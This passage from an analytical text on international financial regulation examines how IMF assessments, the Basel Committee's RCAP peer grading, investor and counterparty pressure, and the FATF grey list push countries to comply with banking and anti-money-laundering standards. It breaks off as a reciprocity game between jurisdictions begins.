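Assessors had often published nothing. By February 2004, for example, China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand had not released a single FSAP or ROSC report. Where assessments did take place, it was easier to check whether a law existed than whether a supervisor had overlooked a bad loan. Walter also points out that if the IMF said publicly that a country's banks were short of capital, the statement could cause a run on them, force a costly rescue and damage the IMF's relations with the government.

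Assessors now grade practice as well as rules. On the current scale, a country that has all the formal rules can still be materially non-compliant with a Core Principle if its supervision is clearly ineffective. For example, the IMF's *Canada* (2025), the separate report on the Core Principles from that year's Canadian assessment, called for more frequent and deeper inspections and described the penalties for weak controls on money laundering as "a weak instrument to induce compliance". The main report covers the kind of problem that Walter found in Thailand. Canadian banks commonly kept loans in the healthiest accounting category after giving struggling borrowers easier terms, and OSFI had detected this but had not set minimum rules to prevent it.

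Indonesia has also become more open. Its central bank once pledged to phase in all 25 Core Principles, according to *Pengaturan Perbankan*, a page on the website of OJK, the country's present supervisor. The country later accepted a full grading, and the IMF's *Indonesia* (2024) credits the supervisor with "good baseline supervision" while calling for more capacity. This lends some support to Walter's concession that demanding standards may encourage real reform over the long term.

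The reply is only partly convincing, because Canada's banks were strong and criticism of their supervisor was unlikely to alarm depositors. An assessor who found hidden losses in a fragile banking system would still face the dilemma that Walter described. The IMF's rules also still allow it to delete market-sensitive information from published reports. Assessors may see data on individual banks and samples of inspection reports, but they do not share these outside the team, even with the Executive Board. Supervisors might refuse to hand over the files without this confidentiality, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the evidence behind a grade.

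### When an outside assessment changes behaviour

Assessors need access to evidence of what supervisors do, enough time to examine it, and the freedom to publish bad news. Two weeks is not long for this work, so they depend heavily on what the authorities tell them beforehand. A government can block publication of the grades, and the IMF has most reason to soften its findings when a country's banks are weak or the country owes it money. The reports are therefore likely to be least candid about these countries, even though readers most need accurate information about them.

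For an assessment to bind a government, a poor grade must also have consequences. A country borrowing from the IMF may lose its next loan instalment, but a country like Canada risks little more than criticism unless investors or other regulators respond to the report. Loan conditions work best when the reform has supporters at home, as it did in South Korea, because they can defend it after the country has repaid the IMF. Poorer countries may also need money and trained staff before they can comply.

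Finally, the grades have to measure something governments care about. A finance minister who reads that compliance with the Core Principles has no robust link to safer banks may reasonably doubt that a better grade is worth a fight with banks or parliament.

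## Published grades and pressure from fellow regulators

The Basel Committee also grades its members, but more narrowly than the IMF does. Its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP), which began in 2012, compares each member's rules with the Basel standards. The graders are officials from other members, so a regulator with a poor grade has to keep working with the people who gave it. The Committee cannot impose a legal penalty for a poor grade.

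### What an official loses by a poor grade

A supervisor who represents a country in Basel may deal with the same colleagues for years. The Committee decides by consensus, so the supervisor needs their agreement to any new standard, and may also need their help with banks that operate across borders. If the country's rules fall short of what the supervisor agreed to, colleagues have reason to discount the supervisor's next promise and to ignore complaints about their own rules. The resulting loss of credibility is lasting, though it may be small in any one year.

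Suppose that fellow regulators notice a departure with probability q, and that the damage to the official's standing then costs s a year. Each year there is a probability d that the official will still be dealing with them the next year. The expected loss is

q × s ÷ (1 − d)

Suppose s is 1 and departing from the standard brings political benefits worth 5. If q and d are both 0.9, the official expects to lose 9 and complies. An official who will probably leave soon, with d at 0.5, expects to lose only 1.8 and departs from the standard. If nobody compares the texts closely and q falls to 0.3, even the long-serving official, with d still at 0.9, expects to lose only 3 and departs from the standard.

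The units are arbitrary, since nobody can measure standing, but the formula shows that the RCAP works mainly by raising q. It has much less effect on people who never attend the Committee, such as members of parliament, because their s is close to zero.

Publishing grades widens their audience beyond regulators, and a bad headline can embarrass a finance minister who has never been to a Basel meeting. After the EU's poor result in 2014, for example, the news site EUobserver wrote that the EU had earned a "fail" grade, according to the press links in European Sources Online's *Statement on Basel Regulatory Consistency Assessment of Basel III implementation*.

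### The adoption dashboard

The first half of the RCAP tracks whether members adopt standards on time. Members report their own progress, and the Committee publishes it on a colour-coded dashboard with links to the domestic rules. The final Basel III standards were due on 1 January 2023. The figures below show the share of members where each group of rules was in effect, and come from the Basel Committee (2025) and its update for 2026. CVA stands for credit valuation adjustment, which covers the risk that a derivative loses value because the other party's credit gets worse.

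| Rules | End-September 2025 | End-September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit risk, operational risk and output floor | Around 80% | Around 85% |
| CVA risk | Nearly 70% | Nearly 70% |
| Market risk | Nearly 40% | More than 40% |

By September 2026, three quarters of members had published rules adopting all the standards due in 2023, and 47% had put all of them into effect. Nearly all members have said their banks must apply the standards by April 2027.

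The rise from 80% to 85% may not reflect any new adoption. The 2025 figures covered 27 members, while the 2026 figures leave out Russia, which has not updated its progress since September 2021. If the same 22 members had the rules in effect in both years, the share would have risen from 81% of 27 members to 85% of 26. The only rules that the Committee reported as newly in effect for the year were one member's market risk rules.

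The dashboard shows delays, but the response has been mild, and members that are years late can evidently still join in calls for prompt implementation. In May 2025 the Committee's oversight group unanimously reaffirmed that it expected full implementation as soon as possible. It repeated this in March 2026, according to the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026).

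### How members grade one another's rules

The second half of the RCAP examines content. The Basel Committee's *RCAP Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) sets out a process that takes about a year.

| Months before publication | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 to 6 | The member compares its own rules with the standard |
| 9 | The Committee's secretariat forms an assessment team and a separate review team |
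| 6 to 4 | Assessors list possible departures and request data |
| 3.5 to 3 | The member receives a draft report with preliminary grades |
| 3 to 2.5 | The member comments, and its last chance to change its rules expires |
| 2.5 to 0.5 | The review team checks the draft, which then goes to the Committee |
| 0 | The Committee publishes the report with the member's response |

A team assessing the rules on risk-weighted assets typically has a leader and six assessors, none of them from the country under review. Two assessors cover each part of the standard. One flags every provision that does not clearly comply, and the other removes differences in wording that have no practical effect. The team then estimates how much each remaining departure changes the reported ratios of a sample of banks, which together should normally hold at least 60% of the relevant banking assets. It also considers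 whether a departure that is harmless now could become important within three years.

Assessors may count domestic guidelines as well as laws if banks and supervisors treat them as binding. One sign of this is that banks believe ignoring a guideline would risk the regulator's "general displeasure". The Committee's test of practical effect is therefore close to the cost test.

Each component of the standard receives a grade, and so do the member's rules as a whole.

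| Grade | Combined effect of the departures on financial stability or fair competition |
|---|---|
| Compliant | None |
| Largely compliant | Limited |
| Partially non-compliant ("materially non-compliant" until 2025) | Significant |
| Non-compliant | Severe, or the member has not adopted the standard |

Rules stricter than the Basel standards count as compliant, but they can't make up for weaker rules elsewhere. The overall grade should normally be no more than one step above the lowest component grade. The Committee approves the report by consensus. The member under review may speak at the meeting but takes no part in the decision, and any dissenting views appear in footnotes.

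Lateness can now affect this grade too. A member that has not published all its final rules on risk-weighted assets by 1 January 2028 will be listed as non-compliant until it publishes them.

The RCAP assesses only written rules. Assessors do not check whether supervisors enforce them or whether banks follow them, so the programme would not have caught the mock compliance that Walter found in East Asia.

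### Amending the rules before publication

The cut-off date gives a member a reason to fix its rules during the review. If an amendment is final by then, the assessors grade the new text and list the correction in an annex. Banks can have a short transition, in principle no longer than six months. A member that needs more time can ask for a delay, ordinarily of no more than three months, if the change would materially improve the rules.

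South Korea used this opportunity in the latest round, which covers the leverage ratio. This rule requires a bank's core capital to equal at least 3% of its total exposures, without weighting them for risk. In *은행 과도한 빚 막는 한국의 자본규제가 국제 평가서 최고 등급 받았다*, published in the Korean edition of HuffPost, 이 (2026) reported that the country's Financial Supervisory Service amended its detailed regulations during the assessment and received the top grade in October 2026. According to the headline, Korea did better than the United Kingdom and Canada, and regulators can use such comparisons at home.

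The United States is a less certain example, because its rules were still in draft when the Committee first reviewed them. In October 2012, preliminary reports found both the American and the European drafts materially non-compliant in some areas, according to Central Banking's *European Commission criticises Basel Committee findings*. The American agencies issued their final rules in July 2013 and received a better overall grade than the EU in 2014. But the public comments and the senators' letters also shaped those rules, so the improvement was not due to the preliminary report alone.

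The Committee said in December 2014 that "many" of the members it had assessed had amended their rules in response to its findings, but gave no number. A total would be hard to interpret, since correcting a definition and raising a capital requirement would each count as one amendment.

### The European and American grades of December 2014

On 5 December 2014 the Basel Committee published its grades for the two largest banking jurisdictions it had yet to assess in full, in *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014) and *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States* (2014).

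| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Components graded | 14 | 13 |
| Compliant | 8 | 7 |
| Largely compliant | 4 | 4 |
| Materially non-compliant | 1 (internal models for credit risk) | 2 (securitisation; standardised approach to market risk) |
| Non-compliant | 1 (counterparty credit risk) | 0 |
| Overall | Materially non-compliant | Largely compliant |

The EU and American component grades are much closer than the overall grades suggest. Under the Handbook's current guidance, the EU's single non-compliant component would normally be enough to limit its overall grade to one step above the bottom. The worst American components were graded one step higher than that component, and the overall American grade was one step higher than the EU's. The World Economic Forum's *Why Europe should comply with new banking rules* (2014) points out that six other members the Committee had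 assessed since early 2013, including China, Brazil and Switzerland, had all been found compliant.

The EU received its lowest grade because European law exempted certain derivatives from the Basel III requirement that banks hold capital against CVA risk. The exempt derivatives included many trades with non-financial companies, pension funds and governments. The problems with internal models mainly concerned loans to governments, companies, and small and medium-sized enterprises.

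The European discount for qualifying SME loans cancelled the Basel III increase in their capital requirement. Basel III raised the requirement for total capital from 8% of risk-weighted assets to 10.5%, including the new capital conservation buffer. European law multiplied the requirement for qualifying SME loans by 0.7619. A €1 million loan with a risk weight of 100% needed €80,000 of capital under the old 8%, and would have needed €105,000 at 10.5%. Multiplying €105,000 by 0.7619 brings it back to €80,000.

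### Brussels defends its departures

The European Commission's *Statement On Basel Regulatory Consistency Assessment Of Basel III implementation* (2014), issued in reply the same day, welcomed the RCAP but disputed parts of the result. It stressed that the EU applied Basel rules to all 8,000 of its banks, although the Committee had designed them for large international ones. It also argued that some of the alleged departures could be compatible with Basel III, that the method might exaggerate their size, and that all 20 banks in the sample held far more capital than the minimum even after correction.

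These points have some merit, since a bank can be well capitalised under a lenient rule, and the RCAP gives a member no credit for extending Basel to small banks. But the banks' strength in 2014 did not justify keeping the exemptions, because a minimum requirement matters most when a bank would otherwise let its capital fall.

The Commission also said that the European Parliament and the Council had introduced the SME discount deliberately, to protect lending, growth and jobs. They already knew that the discount departed from the standard, so the finding gave them no new information. The Commission promised only that the findings "may be taken into account" in supervision and future legislation.

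The credit rating agency Fitch observed that correcting the main problems would require amending the EU's capital regulation (*EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch*, The Global Treasurer, 2014). The European Banking Authority examined the case for redefining or removing the credit valuation adjustment (CVA) exemptions in the medium term, and noted legal constraints on acting sooner.

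More than ten years after the EU received its bad grade, its legislators have not removed the two departures from the Basel standards that contributed most to it, the CVA exemptions and the SME discount. Legislators extended the SME discount to larger loans in 2019. The 2024 regulation that brought the final part of Basel III into EU law adopted the Committee's revised method for calculating CVA risk but kept both departures.

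The grade may have had a slower effect. In 2024 legislators made their concessions on the output floor temporary, which they had not done with the SME discount. They may have wanted to avoid a second embarrassment. But they had other reasons to stay close to Basel, including the EU's commitments to the G20, and there is no direct evidence that the 2014 grade influenced them.

### Do the grades change rules or record them?

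The Korean amendment is good evidence that assessments change rules, because the regulator altered its regulations during a review and obtained the best grade. The Handbook says that the Committee has delayed its discussion of reports in a limited number of cases to accommodate domestic circumstances. The Committee now has a formal procedure for members that want time to finish an amendment, which suggests that members care about the result.

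Top grades are weak evidence that the assessment process changed members' rules. Assessors grade the rules after any amendments, so a member that has corrected serious departures from the standard receives the same grade as one that complied from the start. The annexes listing corrections are better evidence, though they can't show which changes the regulator had already planned.

The EU's case is strong evidence that grades alone don't change rules. A preliminary report in October 2012, when the EU's law was still a draft, gave it more than two years' warning. Legislators passed the law anyway and later kept its main departures from the standards. If embarrassment among colleagues were enough to change rules, the EU should have been especially sensitive to it, because its members were the largest group on the Committee.

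The Korean and European cases are consistent when one considers who had to make the change. The Korean supervisor answered to its colleagues in Basel for the rules and could amend the detailed regulations itself. In the EU, regulators faced the pressure, but legislators wrote the law. The process also favours regulators who can act alone. A member receives its preliminary grades at most a month before the cut-off date, and a three-month extension does little to help a parliament that needs years to pass a law.

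The amendments also tend to be politically easy. A regulator that has already accepted a standard can correct a missing definition without upsetting anyone. The SME discount had a large and well-organised constituency that would have opposed its removal. Grades therefore probably change many small rules and few politically important ones. The small changes are still useful because they add up across a long rulebook, but the overall effect is much weaker than the number of top grades suggests.

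Sometimes the Committee changes the standard instead. In September 2014, three months before the EU received its grade, it decided to make major changes to its CVA requirements. In November 2025 it agreed to review parts of its net stable funding ratio, which limits how far banks can finance long-term assets with short-term money, because assessments had found the same departures in several jurisdictions (Basel Committee, 2025). If many members depart from a provision in the same way, the provision may be badly designed. But revising it can also reward members for refusing together, since a later assessment would find them compliant even though they never changed their own rules.

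The EU's next assessment will be harder to explain away. The Committee will assess how far its members' rules on risk-weighted assets match the standard as of 1 January 2028, and plans to publish the reports on the EU and the United States in the second quarter of 2029. On that date in 2028, the EU's output floor will be 65%, below the full 72.5% required by the Basel timetable. The assessors must also count any changes to the standardised weights that apply only to the floor, such as the EU's reduced weight for unrated companies. If the grade is poor and legislators then end these concessions early, that will be better evidence of influence than anything that followed the 2014 report.

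IOSCO also reviews how its members implement its principles, and it has published a watch list of members that had not signed its information-sharing memorandum. The list was much harder to dispute than a grade because it depended only on whether a member had signed.

### Who has to care about the grade

Pressure from fellow regulators works only on officials who value their standing among them. It is strongest when the official who attends the meetings also writes the domestic rule and expects to stay in the job. Where a legislature has the final say, a bad grade has an effect only if someone turns it into a domestic political problem, which rarely happens with a report on counterparty credit risk.

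The member must also accept the comparison with the standard as fair. The Commission could dismiss part of its grade as a matter of interpretation, which is harder to do when the requirement is numerical. The graders also need independence, because they have the same reason to be polite as the FSB's peer reviewers. The separate review team and the published estimates of each departure's effect reduce this risk but can't remove it, because the committee approves reports by consensus.

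The member also needs time to act between the first findings and publication, and a reason to expect another review soon after. But the EU will have gone more than 14 years between grades for its risk-based capital rules.

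## Pressure from investors, counterparties and host regulators

A poor grade from fellow regulators rarely costs a government money, but investors, foreign banks and other countries' regulators can make departing from a standard much more expensive. Writers on financial regulation often group these pressures together as market discipline, though each comes from a different group that needs different information.

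An investor who doubts a government or a bank usually still lends to it, but at a higher interest rate. A counterparty, the other side of a financial contract, may stop dealing with it. A host regulator can refuse a foreign bank a licence. This is a use of public power rather than market pressure, but the bank loses business in this case too.

| Who acts | What they need to know | What the country or bank loses |
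|---|---|---|
| Investors and credit rating agencies | How far a departure raises the risk of default | Cheaper borrowing |
| Counterparties, mainly large banks that handle payments or finance trade for foreign ones | Whether dealing with this country or bank is still worth the trouble | Payments, credit lines and trade finance |
| Host regulators | Whether the home regulator supervises the whole bank properly | A branch or subsidiary abroad |

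### What investors reward

Before the Asian crisis of 1997, investors could not price some of the most important risks. Few knew how many bad loans South Korean banks held, or how heavily Thailand had intervened in the currency market, because its official reserves figure left out derivatives (Glennerster and Shin 2008, *Does Transparency Pay?*). After the crisis, the IMF promoted common standards partly to help markets work better, and from 1999 it let countries publish its previously confidential reports on them.

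Early research looked for a link between standards and the cost of borrowing. Tiffin, Mulder and Christofides (2003), in *The Link Between Adherence to International Standards of Good Practice*, compared emerging economies' adherence to a broad set of standards with their credit ratings and spreads. A spread is the extra interest a government pays compared with a safe borrower such as the United States. They found that standards mattered, and that accounting standards and property rights were especially important for spreads. But a country with good accounting probably also has good courts and a competent finance ministry, and investors may be rewarding those.

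Glennerster and Shin followed the spreads of 23 emerging economies from January 1999 to June 2002. During that time countries could publish the IMF's annual report on their economy, publish its reports on their observance of standards (the ROSCs), or meet its standard for economic data. Simply comparing spreads before and after would mislead, because governments with good news are more likely to publish, so Glennerster and Shin designed their study to get around this problem.

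Glennerster and Shin used the IMF's review calendar to solve this problem. The IMF reviewed most countries every 12 months, with three months' grace, so when a government first had to decide about publication depended on when its previous review took place, not on recent news. Colombia's turn came in December 1999 and Poland's in March 2000. Glennerster and Shin combined these dates with fixed characteristics of each country that predicted whether it would agree to publish. They then checked whether a country's spread changed more than other countries' spreads in the quarter when they expected that country to become more transparent.

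Spreads fell by 11% on average. A government that had been paying 5 percentage points more than the United States would pay about 4.45 points more, saving $55 million a year on $10 billion of new bonds. The gains were larger for countries that had been less transparent and for those with small debt markets, where private investors have less reason to do their own research.

Other studies also find that investors reward transparency, but they disagree about which kinds. Moretti (2012), in *Transparency and Emerging Market Bond Spreads*, compared changes in spreads across 18 emerging economies based on whether they published reports. Publishing a standards report cut spreads by nearly 0.3 percentage points between 1999 and 2007, while publishing the IMF's annual economic report had a negligible effect. Choi and Hashimoto (2018), in *Does transparency pay?*, used daily data and found that investors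 responded favorably to news that a country had joined the IMF's data standards.

These results are good evidence that investors reward openness, but weaker evidence that they reward compliance. The studies measured whether a government published an assessment, not whether its grades were good. Publication was still a rough sign of compliance, because a government with terrible grades would probably have kept them private. The standards reports also covered subjects from accounting to corporate governance, so the savings cannot be attributed to Basel or IOSCO standards in particular. And because the studies concern what governments pay to borrow, they provide little evidence on whether investors charge more to a bank that is short of capital.

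It is also uncertain how many investors read the reports. According to Glennerster and Shin, about 60% of the international banks that answered a 2003 IMF survey said they used the standards reports in investment decisions, although the annual economic reports were better known. But the survey left out banks that did not respond, and a bank can consult a report without changing the interest rate it charges. Investors want to know whether a borrower will repay them, so they have little reason to study grades on the Core Principles closely if those grades have no robust link to safer banks, as Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache found.

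### What a host regulator asks of a foreign bank

A host regulator sees only the part of a foreign bank that operates in its own country, so it has to rely on the home regulator for the rest. In 1975 the Basel Committee issued its Concordat, which divided responsibility for banks' foreign offices between home and host authorities so that no office would escape supervision (Gurrea-Martínez and Remolina, 2019, *The Dark Side of Implementing Basel Capital Requirements*).

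The United States made good home supervision a condition of entry for foreign banks in 1991, after the international bank BCCI collapsed amid fraud. A foreign bank needs the Federal Reserve's approval to open a branch, and the Federal Reserve must normally find that the home authorities supervise the bank's worldwide business as a whole. It can make an exception if they are actively working towards this. In its approval orders, the Federal Reserve has also commonly recorded whether the home country's capital rules are consistent with the Basel accord. A country outside the Basel Committee can therefore hurt its banks' chances of opening US branches by ignoring the Committee's standards.

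Host regulators put pressure on fewer banks than investors do, because they affect only banks that want to expand abroad. But their pressure on those banks can be much stronger, since a bank can offer investors a higher interest rate but cannot get a licence that way. Host regulators can also get information that investors lack by questioning the home supervisor directly and asking the bank for documents before deciding on the licence.

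### Why developing countries adopted Basel II and III

Basel II and III spread far beyond the Basel Committee's members. *Mind the Gap*, a Global Solutions Initiative policy brief, reports that of 100 non-member jurisdictions surveyed in 2015, 90 were implementing or preparing to implement at least parts of Basel II, and 81 at least parts of Basel III. The brief draws on work by Emily Jones and Alexandra Zeitz, among others. The wider project behind it combined statistical comparisons across countries with case studies of eleven low- and lower-middle-income countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

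The project found that regulators adopted the standards partly out of concern for reputation and competition, not just because they were the best technical answer to local risks. In Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda, politicians who wanted to build financial centres promoted Basel standards to signal sophistication to foreign investors. In Nigeria, the pressure came from large domestic banks that were expanding abroad and wanted to reassure host regulators that they were well regulated at home. Nigeria's own regulators were more reluctant because they feared that rapid change would endanger weaker local banks.

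Unusually, Nigeria's large banks asked for stricter rules, because their gains abroad would outweigh the cost of compliance at home. Banks with no foreign plans would have borne the cost and gained nothing. Banks in the West African Economic and Monetary Union, which do little business abroad, showed little enthusiasm, and it was regulators who pushed for adoption, encouraged by their peers and the IMF. Pressure from host regulators thus seems to work mainly through domestic banks that lobby for the standard.

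Vietnam also had a reason to adopt the standards as a host country. It was opening up to foreign banks, and its regulators wanted a common regulatory language with those banks' home supervisors.

For low- and lower-middle-income countries, the main difficulty in adopting the Basel standards is the complexity of the rules rather than higher capital requirements, since most of these countries already required more capital than Basel III does. Basel II's standardised approach to credit risk relies on credit rating agencies, but in many of these countries the agencies rate only the largest companies. Other parts of the standards deal with derivatives and short-term market funding, which simple banking systems hardly use. Supervisors with few trained staff may spend time on these rules and neglect more pressing local problems, such as sharp swings in commodity prices. Higher risk weights may also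 discourage banks from lending to small firms.

The Global Solutions Initiative brief criticises advice that the FSB, the World Bank and the IMF gave in 2011. They told countries with limited supervisory capacity and few international links to work on the Basel Core Principles first and to adopt the more advanced capital standards at their own pace. The advice makes technical sense, but a country that follows it has no simple way to show foreigners that its banks are sound. Once 90 out of 100 countries say they are adopting Basel II, the announcement no longer sets a country apart, and any country that refuses stands out.

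Many countries have responded by adopting only the simpler parts of the Basel standards, such as the standardised approaches rather than internal models, and Basel III's definition of capital rather than its liquidity ratios. This is often sensible regulation, and it costs less than full adoption while still letting a country say it applies Basel III. It also makes that claim less informative, since two countries that make it may have quite different rules.

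The case studies show what politicians and banks hoped to gain from Basel II more clearly than what they gained. They do not measure whether investors lent more cheaply to Ghana or Kenya because of it, or whether a host regulator would have turned a Nigerian bank away without it. Belief in a penalty can still produce compliance, because the cost test depends on what the addressee expects to lose. But Gurrea-Martínez and Remolina argue that full implementation may leave poorer countries worse off by reducing access to finance. If so, foreign pressure may bind these countries to rules that harm them.

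### How the grey list works

Rules against money laundering are a much clearer case of market pressure. The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to write standards against laundering, and it later extended them to terrorist financing. Its 40 recommendations are not binding, but it publishes the names of countries that fall short of them.

Evaluators, usually a team of about five experts, visit a country for around ten working days. They grade its laws against each recommendation and its results against 11 desired outcomes. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) describes what follows a poor evaluation.

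| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Observation | The country has a year to correct its main deficiencies |
| Action plan | If it has not done enough, the FATF works out a plan with it |
| Grey list | If the country commits to the plan, the FATF names it as under increased monitoring |
| Blacklist | If it refuses, or later makes too little progress, the FATF can call on other countries to take measures against it |

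The FATF updates its lists every February, June and October. FATF's *grey list* (2026), published on 19 June, covers countries that have committed to fix their deficiencies within agreed timeframes. That month the FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina and removed Algeria and Namibia, according to the New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026).

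Kida and Paetzold estimated for the IMF that grey-listing, which does not itself restrict any transaction, reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of quarterly GDP, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.6% to 10.5%. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each fell by around 3% of quarterly GDP or slightly more. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, or about $25 billion a quarter, inflows would be about $1.9 billion lower in each affected quarter.

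Kida and Paetzold's data covered 2000 to 2017, and their main analysis included 81 mostly emerging and developing economies, 28 of which the FATF had listed. Capital flows depend on many things besides the list, including American interest rates, growth and credit ratings. Counting transformations and combinations, they had 2,842 possible control variables. They used lasso, a machine learning method which drops variables that contribute little to a prediction, to select the variables that best predicted capital flows and those that best predicted listing. They then controlled for both sets in an ordinary regression.

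The estimate is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. Only about 0.7% of the observations involved grey-listing. The result also depends on how many quarters around the announcement count as affected. The estimated fall was 4.8% of GDP with one quarter on either side and 8.2% with four. A wider window includes investors who left early or late, but also unrelated events. Kida and Paetzold note that a fall of 7.6% is close to a typical quarterly decline among the countries hit by the Asian crisis, which seems large for an announcement with no legal effect.

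A newer estimate is much smaller. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, studied 86 countries, 45 of which the FATF had listed, and found that inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. To separate the effect of the list from the slow spread of bad news during the evaluation, they also looked for a sudden drop at publication and found one of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, their main estimate implies a loss of $325 million to $650 million a quarter.

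Earlier studies, which Kida and Paetzold summarise, disagreed about whether listing had any effect. One study of 38 tax havens found little effect, and another of 126 countries found no consistent fall in bank inflows. Payment records from SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use, showed that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments from abroad. Lagarda and Verastegui point out that recent results on the FATF's lists change with the choice of countries and the definition of listing. Listing probably reduces inflows for many countries, and the 2026 estimate of the size of the effect is more believable because it is based on more listed countries and on a test of the publication date itself.

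### Banks as enforcers

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that international banks enforce the Financial Action Task Force's standards. Banks treat its list of non-compliant countries as information about risk and move money elsewhere, which raises the cost of staying non-compliant. In her account, this pressure significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism. It works only if banks regard the organisation as a credible judge of a country's policy and the country is competing for their money.

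When foreign banks cut their lending to a listed country, its own banks lobby for new laws and regulations, according to UCLA's summary of Morse's book *The Bankers' Blacklist*. Banks usually oppose tighter rules, but these banks lose money until their government adopts them.

Morse may overstate the grey list's influence. Large banks also check customers against many other lists and buy detailed files on individual clients, so they may learn little from a grey-listing. Her evidence on new laws is easier to accept than any particular estimate of lost money, because a finance minister who fears the list has reason to act even if the real losses would be modest. But that evidence shows only adoption on paper, since a government can criminalise the financing of terrorism without prosecuting anyone.

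### Why a short list moves more money than a long report

The FATF's grey list is easier for banks to act on than an IMF assessment of banking supervision, which grades a country on 29 principles, explains each grade at length and may remain unpublished. A country is either on the grey list or not, and the FATF publishes the list on dates known in advance. Lagarda and Verastegui explain that banks react to the list because many keep country-risk categories in automated compliance systems, which they typically update only when the FATF publishes its statement. An update can trigger closer checks on customers, lower risk limits or the end of a relationship with a local bank, without staff having to read an evaluation or form a view on the country.

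Most payments are processed automatically, so checking one by hand is comparatively expensive. Suppose a large bank handles 10,000 payments a year for a small foreign bank and earns $20 on each, or $200,000 in total. Each payment its software flags costs $60 to review by hand. If the software flags 5% of payments, the reviews cost $30,000 and the relationship is still worthwhile. If a listing raises that share to 40%, the reviews cost $240,000 and the large bank loses money. It may then close the account even if it doesn't suspect the small bank of anything.

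These figures are invented, but they show why counterparties tend to withdraw while investors only raise their price. The large bank could charge more for each payment instead, but it also has to consider its own supervisor. If money laundering later comes to light, the bank will find it hard to explain why it dealt with a country on the grey list, whereas few supervisors would ask why it overlooked a criticism deep in a technical report.

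When a list is public, each bank also knows that the others have the same information. If a bank expects its competitors to withdraw from a country, it has more reason to leave early, before credit there becomes scarce. A long report that readers interpret differently is less likely to make banks withdraw together.

The same simplicity makes the list unfair to some of those it affects. A careful bank in a listed country faces the same suspicion as a careless one, and exporters can lose trade finance although they had no part in the failure. Some money may also move to informal channels, where it is harder to supervise. Lagarda and Verastegui found that removal from the list brought back only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows, probably because banks find it costly to rebuild relationships they have ended. A government under observation can avoid the whole loss by reforming, but a listed one can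 recover only part of it, so the pressure to reform should be strongest before the FATF lists a country.

### Laxity in good times and Basel's disclosure rules

Market pressure may disappear when a standard matters most. In a boom, investors can reward a bank for having little capital. Suppose two banks each have $100 billion of assets and earn $1 billion a year after paying interest. The cautious bank has $8 billion of shareholders' money, so its shareholders earn a 12.5% return. The other has $4 billion and returns 25%, so its shares will look more attractive as long as nothing goes wrong. If both then lose $5 billion on bad loans, the cautious bank survives with $3 billion and the other is insolvent.

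Basel II, the 2004 accord, relied partly on market discipline, meaning pressure from investors, to restrain banks. Its three pillars were minimum capital, review by supervisors, and disclosure, which was supposed to show investors what risks a bank was running. Yet banks entered the crisis of 2008 with too much debt and too few liquid assets. Gurrea-Martínez and Remolina list the mispricing of risk and excessive credit growth among the weaknesses that the crisis exposed. If investors had been disciplining banks, the most indebted ones should have had more trouble borrowing long before 2008.

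Defenders of disclosure can reply that Basel II had barely begun when the crisis started, and that many countries, including the United States, were still implementing it. Banks had also moved risks off their balance sheets into separate entities. Investors therefore lacked the information that the third pillar was meant to provide, and better rules could supply it. The Basel Committee has since prescribed fixed tables that make banks easier to compare. One shows a bank's modelled risk-weighted assets next to the standardised figure, so readers can see how much capital the bank's own models save it.

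Such information probably matters. For example, an investor who saw only Thai Danu Bank's accounts under Thai rules could not have priced the bad loans that Singapore's rules revealed.

But missing information was only part of the problem before 2008. Investors could work out many banks' basic ratio of debt to equity from published accounts, and they kept lending. Some creditors probably expected a government to rescue a large bank, and disclosing a bank's capital cannot change the behaviour of a lender who expects to be repaid whatever happens. Since the crisis, the largest banks have been required to issue debt that absorbs losses if they fail. This addresses the problem more directly because the holders of that debt have a reason to read the disclosure tables, though it is doubtful that they will still read them late in a long boom.

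### When market pressure is strong enough

This pressure works only if the country or bank needs something that foreigners can withhold. Lagarda and Verastegui found the largest falls in inflows among emerging and developing economies and among countries more open to trade and capital. A government that borrows mostly at home and a bank with no plans to expand abroad are less exposed. Some small financial centres may even attract business through lax rules, which is consistent with Brummer's theory.

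Investors, counterparties and host regulators also need their own reasons to act on a standard. Banks respond to the grey list partly because their supervisors may punish them for handling criminal money. Investors face no such penalty for buying the bonds of a bank with weak capital, so they will demand a higher return only if the weakness seems likely to cause a loss. Host regulators have a clearer motive, since a badly supervised foreign bank could fail on their territory.

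Investors, counterparties and host regulators need different kinds of information. Investors can use detailed figures if the figures are comparable across banks and the investors expect to bear the losses. Counterparties respond best to a public, regularly updated verdict from a body they trust. A host regulator can use confidential and complicated evidence, but only about banks that apply to enter its market. The Basel Committee publishes grades for its members' rules, but it has no equivalent of the Financial Action Task Force's grey list, and a bank's software cannot act on a grade of "largely compliant".

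## Reciprocity between large jurisdictions and the delay of final Basel III

The United States and the European Union have less reason than Ghana or Vietnam to worry about what foreign investors or host regulators think of their bank rules. They pay more attention to each other. A large jurisdiction will often apply a costly standard if its rivals do, because its banks then won't lose business to theirs. This can spread a standard quickly, but if one rival holds back, the others have reason to do the same. Since 2023 this has happened with part of the final Basel III package.

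### Two games that differ in one payoff

Suppose that jurisdictions A and B must each decide whether to apply a capital rule or wait. If both apply it, each gets a safer banking system at a moderate cost, for a payoff of 3. If both wait, nothing changes and each gets 0. A jurisdiction that applies the rule alone loses so much business that its payoff is −1. Its rival gains business worth 4, but regulators in the complying jurisdiction then restrict the rival's banks, which lowers the rival's payoff from 4 to 2. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

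| | B applies | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A applies** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **A waits** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

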